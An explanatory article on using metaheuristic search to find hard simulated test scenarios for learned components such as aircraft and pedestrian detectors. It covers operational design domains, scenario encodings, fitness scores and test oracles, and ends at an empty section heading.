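# Finding hard test scenarios for learned components with metaheuristic search

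## What it means to test a learned component with scenarios

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It is usually a deep neural network, such as one that finds pedestrians in a car's camera image or other aircraft in the view from a cockpit. Scenario-based testing places the component in simulated situations, with chosen speeds, distances, light and weather, and checks what it does. Testers can't simulate every situation, so they need a way to choose which ones to run. One way is metaheuristic search, which runs some scenarios, scores each by how close it came to a failure, and uses the scores to choose the next ones. The idea comes from work on ordinary programs in the 1970s, and researchers began applying it to driver assistance systems in the early 2000s.

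### What an average leaves out

An aircraft detector has to detect an intruder (another aircraft on a possibly conflicting path) while there is still time to turn away. The usual test is to run the detector's neural network on a fixed set of labelled images held back from training and count how many it gets right. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark for this task, with 72,000 photorealistic images of intruders in varied light, weather, location and relative position.

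A network can have a high average score on such a set and still fail every time on a rare combination of conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the images show dusk, 5% show haze and 4% show the intruder low against dark terrain, and that these conditions occur independently. All three then occur together in one image in 10,000, or about seven images in a set of 72,000. Missing the intruder in all seven would lower the network's accuracy by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Smyers and colleagues also supply a tool that computes accuracy on slices of the data, which are subsets that share some condition. The tool helps when a single condition causes the failures. It would barely help here, because only one dusk image in 500 also has the other two conditions, so the dusk score would fall by only 0.2 points.

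Pedestrian detection has the same problem. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) discussed test methods with 21 practitioners at one long-established carmaker, who had seen a perception system partly or entirely miss people because of the colour of their clothes, for example when the clothes blended into the background. Ordinary clothes against an ordinary background can cause such a failure, and driving more miles is a poor way to find these combinations. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a car would need to drive more than 11 billion miles on the road to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. Some cases, such as a person stepping out close in front of the car, are also too dangerous to stage.

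### The terms of the trade

Verification checks whether a component meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. A detector that meets a requirement about airliners might still be of little use at an airfield full of gliders. Falsification is the search for a counterexample, which is a permitted situation in which the component violates a requirement. One counterexample refutes the claim that the component meets the requirement, but a search that finds none proves much less. Most search methods for hard scenarios are attempts at falsification.

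A scenario is permitted if it falls within the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which the system or component is meant to work. In practice, this boundary is imprecise. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* that they knew of no method for defining an ODD completely, so engineers will sometimes disagree about whether a failure counts against the system or occurred in conditions it was never built for.

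Testers describe scenarios within the ODD at two levels of detail. A logical scenario is a kind of situation with named parameters and a permitted range for each. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a car drives at between 10 and 20 metres per second. A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter, such as 15 metres per second for the car's speed, and only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator. The search space is the set of concrete scenarios that a search may choose from.

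A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a run passed. "No collision" is an easy oracle to state, but "the detector noticed the aircraft in time" is harder because someone has to define "in time".

The system under test, which the oracle judges, may be the learned component alone or the whole vehicle, and a failure of the component does not always cause the vehicle to fail. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sudden glare that makes a camera-based detector lose the vehicle ahead for one frame. The object tracker downstream will very likely keep estimating that vehicle's position during the missed frame, and the car will drive on normally. A component test would record a miss, but a test of the whole car would probably record a pass.

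Finally, a component can be tested with fixed inputs or in a closed loop. In fixed-input testing, the images or sensor readings are chosen beforehand, and the component's outputs don't affect them. In closed-loop testing, the outputs affect later inputs. For example, if the car brakes, the next image comes from a slower car. Recorded drives suit only fixed-input testing. Zhong and colleagues point out that a simulation built on recorded data soon becomes unrealistic once the tested car leaves the path of the car that made the recording. AVOIDDS supports both kinds of testing, with an image set for fixed-input tests and a simulator in which detections feed a collision avoidance task.

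### Once round the loop

In a small example from the German Aerospace Center, Lukić, Sprockhoff and colleagues (2023) tested an object detector meant to spot other aircraft from on board an aeroplane (*Iterative Scenario-Based Testing in an Operational Design Domain*).

They first described the scenario in Cameo, a modelling tool for systems engineers. The model lists the aircraft that take part and the waypoints each one flies through, with latitude, longitude, altitude and airspeed. Filling in the values gives a concrete scenario, which scripts turn into input files for FlightGear, an open-source flight simulator. In the scenario they ran, a passenger jet and the user's own Cessna fly towards each other and narrowly miss. During the run, a Python program reads the parameters from the simulator and logs them with the detector's result. The tester then compares the log with the ODD, changes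 a parameter in the model, and starts again.

Their simplified ODD has two parameters. The detector should correctly detect an intruding Boeing 737 when the intruder flies between 100 feet below and 100 feet above the tester's own aircraft, and when the speeds of the two aircraft add up to no more than 500 knots. Weather and light are absent, although Lukić and colleagues say that a complete ODD would need environmental conditions of this sort. The first run kept the altitude difference at 100 feet and the second raised it to 200:

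| Latitude of intruder | Combined speed in first run (knots) | Detected in first run (100 ft)? | Detected in second run (200 ft)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.970 | 400 | no | no |
| 63.974 | 399 | no | no |
| 63.978 | 400 | no | yes |
| 63.982 | 399 | yes | yes |
| 63.986 | 400 | yes | yes |
| 63.990 | 403 | yes | no |
| 63.994 | 399 | no | no |
| 63.998 | 400 | no | no |

Every row of the first run lies inside the ODD, and the detector found the jet in three rows out of eight. Neither ODD parameter can explain why it found the jet in some rows and not others. The altitude difference never changed, and the rows with a combined speed of exactly 400 knots include one hit and three misses. The intruder's position, which is not in the ODD, does change from row to row. The likely cause is the distance between the two aircraft, since a distant jet covers only a few pixels and a jet that has gone past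 is out of view. But the log has only the intruder's position, which is not enough to calculate the distance.

Lukić and colleagues read the log more generously, taking the ODD to hold for these values because the detector succeeded in some rows. After the second run, again with three hits, they widen the altitude range to 200 feet above. Whether this is justified depends on the oracle, and they leave oracles to future research. If one detection at any point in the encounter is enough, both runs pass. If the detector must find the aircraft in every row inside the ODD, the first run fails and the second doesn't justify widening the range. A pilot would presumably want detection early enough to turn away, but checking for that requires the missing distance. Even if one detection is enough, there is very little evidence for the new range, because neither run had the intruder below the Cessna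 or a combined speed far from 400 knots. Lukić and colleagues present this as a minimal working example of a method and don't claim to have evaluated the detector.

Although the example uses a simulator, it is a fixed-input test, because the set-up logs the detections and neither aircraft reacts to them. When Lukić and colleagues write of a future "closed loop", they mean that software would drive the whole test cycle. In the version they ran, a person looked at the first log and decided to try 200 feet next, which is manageable with two parameters. They say that looking for the boundaries by hand takes far too long when there are many parameters. Metaheuristic search automates the choice of the next scenario.

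### Letting the scores choose

A metaheuristic is a general search procedure that needs only a score for each scenario, not a formula for the system it is testing. The tester writes a fitness function that scores each run by how close it came to a failure. The simplest procedure, hill climbing, starts from one random scenario, tries its neighbours (the same encounter 20 feet higher, or 10 knots faster), moves to any neighbour with a better score, and stops when no neighbour is better. McMinn (2004), in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, describes how it can get stuck on a small peak when there is a higher one elsewhere, or on a plateau where all the neighbours score the same. A fitness function has to measure degrees of nearness to failure because a yes or no for each encounter would produce plateaus almost everywhere. Other metaheuristics get off small peaks by sometimes accepting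 a worse scenario, as simulated annealing does, or by keeping a population of scenarios and recombining them, as genetic algorithms do.

Programmers used these methods to test ordinary software long before anyone applied them to systems that use cameras. The EvoSuite team, whose tool generates tests for Java programs, dates the first publication to 1976, when Webb Miller and David Spooner described how to automatically find floating-point inputs that make a program follow a chosen path through its code. McMinn uses a toy program to show why random inputs do badly at this. The program classifies a triangle from its three side lengths, and one branch runs only if all three are equal. With random whole numbers from 1 to 100, that happens on average once in 10,000 tries.

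In 1990 Bogdan Korel extended the idea with a score for how far a condition in the code is from being true. Suppose the sides are 10, 20 and 30, and the path requires the second to exceed the third, so the distance is 10. Changing the first side doesn't affect the distance, lowering the second increases it, and raising the second reduces it. The search therefore keeps raising the second side until it reaches 31 and the program takes the desired branch. The search only has to run the code, read the distance and try again, without understanding the program.

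Later work searched for faults directly, because a test can execute a faulty line without exposing the fault. Nigel Tracey and colleagues searched for legal inputs that made a function produce an output its specification forbids, scoring each input by how close it came to doing so. This is falsification in the sense above. McMinn reports a trial on about 170 deliberately faulty versions of the software for a nuclear protection system. Simulated annealing and a genetic algorithm exposed the faults in all of them. Hill climbing and random testing also scored above 90%, so the high scores may partly reflect how easy the faults were to find.

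Evolutionary search moved to vehicles when Oliver Bühler and Joachim Wegener used it to test an automated parking system. Each candidate was a concrete scenario that specified the dimensions of a parking space and the car's starting position. Its score was the smallest distance between the car and the area it must not touch, measured over the simulated manoeuvre. McMinn reports that more than 25 of about 900 simulated scenarios had collisions. In many of these, the parking space was some way off and the car started close to an obstacle on one side, which gave the developers a weakness to work on. The search also exposed a fault in the simulator, whose imprecise position calculations caused some of the impacts. The search can find such faults because it favours any scenario that lowers the distance, whether the cause is a bug in the car or in the simulator. A further paper, *Automatic Testing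 of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation* (Bühler and Wegener, 2004), compared this distance score with one computed from an area. The search converged faster with the area-based score.

Search-based testing reached perception about a decade later, when Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues published *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016). The paper applied search to an industrial system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians and warn the driver. The neural networks in the title predict scores to save simulation time, and the paper describes the detector itself only as image processing and object recognition. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. Trying ten values for each of these five variables would make 100,000 scenarios, which would take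 about 139 days to simulate at an average of two minutes each. Each search in the experiment had 150 minutes, enough for roughly 75 simulations. The approach still found scenarios in which the system missed a pedestrian in the most dangerous zone ahead of the car, or reacted only just before the collision. An expert at the partner company confirmed that manual testing had not produced these scenarios.

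*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists descendants of this work for drones and robots as well as cars. Song and colleagues searched for research on testing end-to-end driving systems, in which a learned model takes over most of the chain from sensors to steering, and found 17 papers relevant to the carmaker's two most pressing questions. Eight of them generate scenarios by search or from constraints. The industry practitioners liked several of these methods and said they already used techniques similar to one of them. But they objected to an evolutionary method that rewrites scenarios freely, because many of their own scenarios are recordings that their tools cannot yet fully modify. One of the two questions was how to argue that testing is complete, and only one of the 17 papers addressed it.

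## Turning operating conditions into a search space

Every search described so far began with a short list of variables that someone had chosen, such as the five in the pedestrian study by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues. To turn an ODD into such a list, engineers have to decide which of its conditions become parameters, what values each may take and which combinations make no sense. These decisions limit what any later search can find.

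### Parameters, types and ranges

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another. The ranges are often easy to settle. The relations are harder, and some are almost impossible to define beforehand because they depend on processes as complicated as the weather. It is easy to rule out snow at 25 °C, but hard to specify which combinations of fog and wind can occur at a given airfield. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD needs more general concepts than a tree of conditions. For example, a tree that lists fog under weather and junctions under roads has no obvious place for a relation between fog and junctions.

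*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) allows numerical, ordinal and categorical parameters. Speed is numerical, rain graded as none, light or heavy is ordinal, and car model is categorical. The type matters because most searches move in small steps. A step from 10 to 11 metres per second gives a similar scenario, but if a tester numbers ten car models from 1 to 10, model 5 is no more like model 6 than like model 1. A search that treats these numbers as quantities will look for a trend that isn't there, so it should change a categorical parameter to any other value with equal probability.

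Testers usually vary only some of the conditions they could. *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (2020) tested a network from the company IEE that marks 27 points on a driver's face, as part of a gaze detector. The experiment varied the face model, of which there were ten, and the head's roll, pitch and yaw, each between −30 and +30 degrees, because IEE mainly wanted to know about different postures and drivers. IEE's simulator could also change the light and the camera position, which the experiment kept fixed. This was a sensible way to narrow the search, but the results hold only for the light and camera position used.

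The range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. For a car-following scenario, *Vectorized Scenario Description and Motion Prediction for Scenario-Based Testing* (Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller, 2023) sets the tested car's starting speed between 8 and 16 metres per second, and the starting speed of the car in front within 4 metres per second of the tested car's. This excludes pairs of speeds at which the two cars would hardly interact.

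### Ruling out impossible combinations

Dependent ranges cannot express every rule, but testers can handle forbidden combinations in three other ways. One is rejection, which discards the combination and draws again. This works well when most draws are valid, but if four independent conditions each hold in one draw out of ten, only one draw in 10,000 passes all four.

Repairing an invalid candidate makes it valid but can distort the search. For example, a swarm search often moves some candidates outside the permitted ranges. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, tried two repairs. One stopped these candidates at the edge, but they stuck there and covered less of the failure region. The study used the other repair instead, which bounces candidates back into the space.

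The third way is a penalty, which keeps the invalid candidate but worsens its score according to how badly it breaks the rules. *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (Babikian, Semeráth and Varró, 2023) uses penalties to turn verbal descriptions of traffic into exact starting positions. A tester states relations between vehicles, such as "close to", "behind" or "can see". Software translates each relation into an inequality, so that "medium distance" means a distance between two set limits. For most relations, the penalty is the distance or angle by which a vehicle misses its permitted area. A metaheuristic changes the positions until every penalty is practically zero. This search produces a valid starting scene, and looking for failures is a later step.

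Babikian and colleagues compared this penalty search with Scenic, a scene description language whose tool relies on rejection. With two vehicles, Scenic was at least 13 times faster. With four, it almost never found a valid scene within ten minutes, while the penalty search succeeded in 56–75% of runs, depending on the map. Rejection doesn't explain the whole gap, because Scenic could not express some of the relations. The experimenters removed those from its input but still counted a scene as a success only if it satisfied them by chance. The penalty search has a weakness too, since two overlapping cars add 1 point to the penalty however much they overlap, which creates a plateau. On the hardest map, the best version of the penalty search reached seven vehicles, with a success rate of 16% under a two-hour limit.

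Some scene descriptions have no valid solution. If a description puts one car both close to and far from another, a rejection sampler will keep drawing samples forever, and the tester can't tell whether the scene is impossible or merely rare. Babikian and colleagues' tool checks the relations for contradictions before it searches. The check misses some contradictions, but any description it flags is impossible to satisfy.

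### Generating scenarios from an ODD model

Other methods start from the ODD itself. In *Automated Scenario Generation from Operational Design Domain Model for Testing AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2024) worked with ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. They want to combine it with AI to save memory. They used a model of the ODD to generate 1,800 scenarios of near collisions between two aircraft, ran them automatically in FlightGear and checked the logged advice against predefined requirements.

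*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) crosses 21 driving behaviours with six layers of conditions to produce families of scenarios. Its test oracle changes with the conditions, so a car must keep a longer time to collision to pass in poor visibility. A run can also start inside the operational design domain (ODD) and then leave it, as when an aircraft climbs out of its permitted altitude band. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) therefore recommends ODD descriptions that software can use both to generate tests and to check whether a scenario stays within bounds.

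### What the encoding leaves out

An encoding is a rule that turns a list of numbers into a scenario. The search changes only those numbers, so it can find only scenarios that the encoding can produce.

For a pedestrian crossing, the list can be as short as three numbers. In the valet-parking study by Sorokin and colleagues, these are the car's speed (0.3 to 3 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 metres per second) and when the pedestrian sets off (0 to 5 seconds). None of them describes clothing, so the search could find the clothing failures reported to Song and colleagues only if the one simulated pedestrian happened to wear a colour that causes them.

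Describing a road takes a longer list of numbers. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) defines a road by nine control points joined by a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve that runs through all but the first and last points. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) stores the same sort of curve as the direction and length of each segment. A road with five segments then becomes ten numbers, such as angles of −90, −110, 173, −120 and −140 degrees and lengths of 10, 20, 18, 17 and 15. A genetic algorithm can turn the last segment by 10 degrees, or swap everything after the third segment between two roads. Not every list gives a usable road, as *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) notes. For example, the road may cross itself.

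Two encodings of the same roads can differ in how well they suit a search. Each piece of a Catmull-Rom spline depends on only four control points, so moving one point changes only the nearby road. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa, 2021) uses Bézier curves, where moving one point reshapes the whole road. A search that has found a difficult bend can probably keep it more easily with the spline while changing the rest of the road. A single curve of either kind has no junctions, so it can't reveal failures at them. *RoadGen* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) joins eight types of adjustable road component, which varies the network's layout as well as its shape.

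Sorokin and colleagues also tested a classifier of handwritten digits, describing the pen strokes as Bézier curves. The search moves a point on a curve and converts the result back into an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The new image looks something like a different person's handwriting, whereas changing the 784 pixels one by one would mostly produce speckle. However, the search can't find any failures on speckled or smudged scans. Similarly, IEE's network may fail in dim light or when the driver's head turns 40 degrees, but no search over the chosen angles and faces would show it.

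Running such a search for longer doesn't help, because if every scenario is set at noon, none will test dusk. Some omissions are also hard to notice because nobody decided on them. Winkelmann and colleagues point out that a concrete scenario still lacks properties, such as the materials of objects, that are set only when someone builds the scenario in a particular simulator. These properties can change the outcome of a run without appearing in the search space.

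### Testing the component alone or the whole system

A tester can apply the parameters to the component's input, for instance by adding fog to a recorded image, or to the environment in which the whole system runs. The first takes far less time. IEE's simulator took about 6 seconds to make a labelled face image, while a simulated drive took up to 20–30 minutes in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021).

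That study put three steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios each, once with fixed inputs and once in a closed loop. A network passed on fixed inputs if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and in the closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two results differed in 41, 57 and 54 of the 90 scenarios for the three networks respectively. In 150 of these 152 cases, the network passed on fixed inputs but failed in the closed loop.

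This happens because small errors add up. The experimenters chose 2.5 degrees because an error of that size takes a car at 30 km/h a metre off course in 2.7 seconds. By the same arithmetic, a steady error of 1 degree does so in about 7 seconds. In one scenario the error stayed below 1 degree on every image, and the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre. A fixed-input test can't show this, because every image comes from the correct position. However, the networks failed 224 of the 270 closed-loop runs, so the rate of disagreement may not carry over to networks that drive better.

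Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found the same gap in both directions on a real car. They tested 72 disturbances on recorded camera and laser data, then applied those that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat on a city street. One kind of noise in the laser data left 96% of detections intact on the recordings, yet the car failed at all three strengths. Randomly removing laser points left only 74% of detections intact, but the car completed the route at the highest strength. During the drives, vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared between frames, which probably disrupted the planner more than a steady loss would have. The car made 119 runs, about one per setting, so any single result could be luck, but the mismatch recurs across many disturbances.

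How well a fixed-input test predicts driving also depends on what it measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for end-to-end driving systems. Among seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the recorded human path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop score. One reason, given in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that such measures penalize a safe path that differs from the human's. A score based on collisions, staying on the road and progress correlated much better with the closed-loop score, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Even so, the system with the best safety scores came third on fixed inputs and fifth in the closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that fixed-input tests are more informative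 when the scenarios are hard and varied, but its two kinds of test still ranked two leading systems in opposite orders.

Component tests can also raise false alarms. *MoDitector* (2025) added moderate noise to the outputs of a driving system's modules, and at most 17% of runs failed. Components therefore need closed-loop runs whether they pass or fail on fixed inputs, and after a failure, the run shows whether that failure matters. The 2021 steering study looked for conditions under which either kind of test could replace the other, but its best rule for predicting when they would agree was right only 71% of the time.

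### Why a grid is no way out

Testing every combination of evenly spaced parameter values becomes impractical as parameters are added. With *k* values for each of *n* parameters, it takes *k*ⁿ runs. Sorokin and colleagues did this for the three valet-parking parameters, to map where the system fails. At 25 values each, the grid took 15,625 runs and about 43 hours, or ten seconds per run. At that rate, six parameters would take 25⁶ runs, about 244 million, and roughly 77 years. A thousand computers would cut this to four weeks, but adding two more parameters would raise it to 48 years.

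A coarser grid is feasible but leaves large gaps. Five values for each of six parameters also require 15,625 runs, but the pedestrian's starting times would then be 1.25 seconds apart instead of 0.2. A car at 3 metres per second covers almost 4 metres in that time, so the pedestrian might cross safely ahead of the car at one grid point and safely behind it at the next, and the grid would miss a collision at a starting time between the two. Even with 25 values per parameter, Sorokin and colleagues could not rule out failure regions smaller than the gaps in their grid.

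Realistic lists of parameters are longer still. The steering study had 32 parameters, all categorical, with more than 2³² combinations. At 20 minutes each, the combinations would take over 160,000 years to run. The experimenters ran 90, chosen so that every pair of values from different parameters appeared together at least once.

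## Scoring a test run

Because running a full grid is infeasible, a search has to choose its next scenarios using results from the few it has run, and most of those runs will be passes. The test oracle labels every pass the same way, so the fitness function must also rank passes by how close they came to failing.

Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, against simulated oncoming cars. Autoware drove at 30 km/h in the innermost lane, and the other car approached at 10 km/h. Autoware avoided a collision in all three runs in which the other car made a U-turn and all nine in which it briefly swerved out of its lane. At the worst moment of each U-turn run, the cars were about 1.3 seconds from colliding, assuming neither changed speed or direction.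 In the swerve runs, they were between 0.01 and 0.17 seconds from colliding. An oracle that checks only for collisions would pass all twelve runs, but a score based on these times would direct a search towards the swerves.

A search that receives only pass or fail verdicts cannot rank the scenarios that pass. In an invented example, one scenario in 200 fails and the search starts with 20 random scenarios. There is a 90% chance that all 20 pass, which would leave the search no basis for preferring any of them. *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019) likewise says that if every unsuitable scenario gets the same penalty score, the optimiser performs like random selection.

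*OpenSBT* (2023) describes a software framework for search-based testing. The framework uses one function to guide the search and a separate one to determine whether a run was critical. Users have to define both because they depend on the scenario, although the framework supplies some common scores.

### Common scores

A score is usually the most dangerous value that one quantity reaches during the run. The scores below all fall as a run gets closer to failure, so a search would minimise them.

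| Score | Formula | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | minₜ *d*(*t*) | *d* is the gap to the other road user at time *t* |
| Minimum time to collision | minₜ *d*(*t*) / *c*(*t*) | *c* is the speed at which the gap is closing; moments when it isn't closing don't count |
| Lane margin | *w* − maxₜ *y*(*t*) | *y* is the distance from the lane's centre, *w* the largest distance allowed |
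| Confidence margin | *p*(correct label) − largest *p*(other label) | *p* is the classifier's confidence in a label |
| Requirement margin, for "always keep the safe distance" | minₜ (*d*(*t*) − *s*(*t*)) | *s* is the safe distance at time *t* |

Distance and time to collision can indicate different levels of danger. A car that follows another at a constant gap of 3 metres, both at 100 km/h, has no time to collision because the gap isn't closing, but it is in great danger if the car ahead brakes. In a slow queue, the same gap is ordinary. Hauer and colleagues therefore subtract a safe distance, which depends on the cars' speeds and positions, from the actual distance. The result is a signed margin, where 4 means that the car always had at least 4 metres to spare and −2 means that it came 2 metres too close. The same number can guide the search and serve as the oracle, with zero as the boundary.

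Signed margins also work for more complicated requirements. A requirement that must hold at every moment takes the minimum over time. If two conditions must both hold, the margin is the smaller of their two margins, and if either is enough, it is the larger. Take the rule "whenever the car moves faster than 1 m/s, it must stay at least 2 metres from people". At each moment the car must be slow enough or far enough away, so the margin is

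minₜ max(1 − *v*(*t*), *d*(*t*) − 2),

where *v* is the car's speed. A car that does 1.5 m/s at 1.2 metres from a pedestrian gets max(−0.5, −0.8), so it breaks the rule by 0.5.

This formula mixes metres with metres per second, so the choice of units can change the ranking. If one run passes by 0.1 metres and another by 0.2 m/s, the first looks closer to failure. If distance is measured in centimetres instead, the first run's margin becomes 10 and the second run looks closer. To avoid this, testers can put both parts on a common scale or keep them as separate scores.

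All the time-based scores in the table keep a run's worst moment, which an average can hide. Suppose a car stays 5 centimetres from the lane's centre for 29 seconds and then strays 1.8 metres from it for one second. Its average error is 11 centimetres. A car that is 30 centimetres off throughout has a worse average but never leaves its lane, so a search guided by the average would favour the harmless run. The fixed-input steering tests in the previous section had this weakness, since they passed a network based on its average error.

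A weighted sum can similarly hide a danger. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) records a pass/fail verdict for each run and a criticality score, which is the weighted sum of four terms: time to collision, minimum distance, shortfall from the safe distance, and how early a collision occurs. If the weights were equal and each term ran from 0 to 1, a run with 0.9 on time to collision and 0.3 on the rest would score lower than a run with 0.5 on everything. The paper uses the sum only for later analysis. During the search, its method tracks the recent collision rate and times to collision instead.

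The confidence margin is used for classifiers, which often have no sequence of events to score. If a network reads a handwritten 5 as an 8 with confidence 0.8 and gives the correct label 0.15, the margin is 0.15 − 0.8 = −0.65. Any negative margin means that the network misread the image. However, Sorokin and colleagues set their three oracles at −0.5, −0.7 and −0.95, so this image fails only the first, and a misread image with a margin of −0.3 would pass all three. Their search also minimised the average brightness of the pen strokes, because faint digits are harder to read. This steers the search towards images that are more likely to fail, but brightness is not part of the oracles.

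### The valet-parking scores

The automated valet-parking study by Sorokin and colleagues uses two scores for one requirement. The system under test drives a car to a parking space without a human, using a laser-based object detector, a path planner and a path follower. A pedestrian, hidden at first behind an object, walks across the car's path from the right. The requirement is that the car keeps a minimum distance from people and objects whenever it moves faster than a set speed.

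The search chooses the car's speed (0.3 to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 m/s) and the pedestrian's start time (0 to 5 s).

After each run, software computes two scores from the recorded positions and speeds. The first is an adapted distance, which combines the pedestrian's distances from the car along and across its path. It gives better scores when the pedestrian is in front of the car, because a pedestrian one metre in front is in more danger than one a metre to the side. The second is the car's speed when it was closest to the pedestrian.

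Neither score is enough alone. A car that stops just short of the pedestrian gets an excellent distance score even though it behaved correctly, and a car that drives fast while the pedestrian is still far away gets an excellent speed score. The search therefore looks for runs that do well on both, and the next section explains how it sorts them.

The signs need some care. Search problems are usually written as minimisation, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do in *LeGEND*, but a high speed is the dangerous direction. The speed score is therefore negative: a car doing 2.4 m/s at the closest moment scores −2.4. The distance score also becomes more negative as the danger grows, so −0.9 is closer than −0.7, and neither is a distance in metres. A run fails when both scores are below their thresholds. Sorokin and colleagues tried three pairs of thresholds to make the failure region larger or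 smaller:

| Failure region | Distance score below | Speed score below | Car's speed at the closest moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | −0.7 | −1 | over 1 m/s |
| Medium | −0.8 | −2 | over 2 m/s |
| Small | −0.9 | −2 | over 2 m/s |

Changing the thresholds changes which runs count as failures but not their scores. The thresholds also rule out failures in much of the search space. The search chooses the car's maximum speed, so no scenario with a value of 2 m/s or less can fail under the medium or small definition. Such values make up 63% of the range. Even under the large definition, a car that touches the pedestrian at 0.9 m/s passes.

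The oracle also misses some violations of the written requirement. Suppose the car drives at 3 m/s until it is too close to the pedestrian, then brakes hard and creeps to a halt even closer. It breaks the requirement while still moving fast, but the run passes because the speed score comes from the closest moment, when the car has almost stopped. The min and max formula above would catch this failure because it checks speed and distance together at every moment.

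### Collisions that nobody could avoid

The search controls when the valet-parking pedestrian steps out. A car travelling at 3 m/s that brakes at 6.5 m/s² needs about 0.7 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If the pedestrian appears half a metre ahead, the car will hit them however good its detector is. The run can still get excellent scores, so the search will favour similar runs.

Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, faced this problem when testing an industrial partner's path planner. They call a collision avoidable if another configuration of the planner avoids it in the same scenario. One of their methods searched first for a collision and then for a configuration that prevented it. This sometimes found no avoidable collisions, because the first search could settle on collisions too severe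 for any configuration to prevent. Searching for the collision and the configuration together found more avoidable collisions. Tran and colleagues object that this definition depends on the design of one planner and assumes that bad settings cause the failures. A collision caused by a blind spot in the detector might look unavoidable because no planner setting would prevent it.

Tran and colleagues compare the tested system with a model of a careful human driver from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 40 km/h, the car travels almost 13 metres in that time. If the model driver avoids the collision, the tested system should too. In scenarios where the model driver barely avoids a collision, Autoware, Autoware with an added safety controller, and six learned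 driving agents collided in 176 of 426 runs in total. Every scenario also had at least one run without a collision, which is good evidence that the standard set by the model driver is achievable.

A reference driver can also show how many of a generator's collisions are useful, which a collision count alone cannot. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, replay each collision with the other vehicle's path fixed and a careful driver in place of the tested system. They attribute the collision to the system only if the careful driver avoids it. By this test, the system was responsible for 7.3% of the collisions from the generator STRIVE and 44.8% of those from SafeSim.

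With their own generator, CARS, 88.7% of the collisions were avoidable. Its reward has no term for avoidability, which is tested afterwards by replay, but it favours a sustained approach before the impact, which probably gives a careful driver more time to brake. The result also depends on the driver model used as the reference. Two other models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and 73.8% of the collisions were avoidable under all three. The models can brake but not steer, which is one reason the main figure fell to 57.5% at roundabouts.

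Simpler tests are more lenient. Ghazal and colleagues call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance, *v*²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres. At 20 m/s, that distance is about 32 metres. The formula includes no reaction time, and a one-second delay would add 20 metres. By this test, about 60% of their collisions were avoidable, with 40% in one set-up and 80% in another with a different speed policy. They chose the limits themselves and treat the result as weak evidence. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that an ideal system acting about two seconds before impact could have avoided over 90% of its generated accidents. An ideal system can avoid far more accidents than a driver that can only brake after a human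 delay, so these percentages can't be used to rank the generators.

All of these tests can filter collisions after a search, but by then the search may have used its budget on collisions that the car had no chance of avoiding. In *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tuncali and Fainekos (2019) instead score each run with a cost function that guides the search towards near misses and collisions that the car could almost have avoided.

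### Who caused the crash

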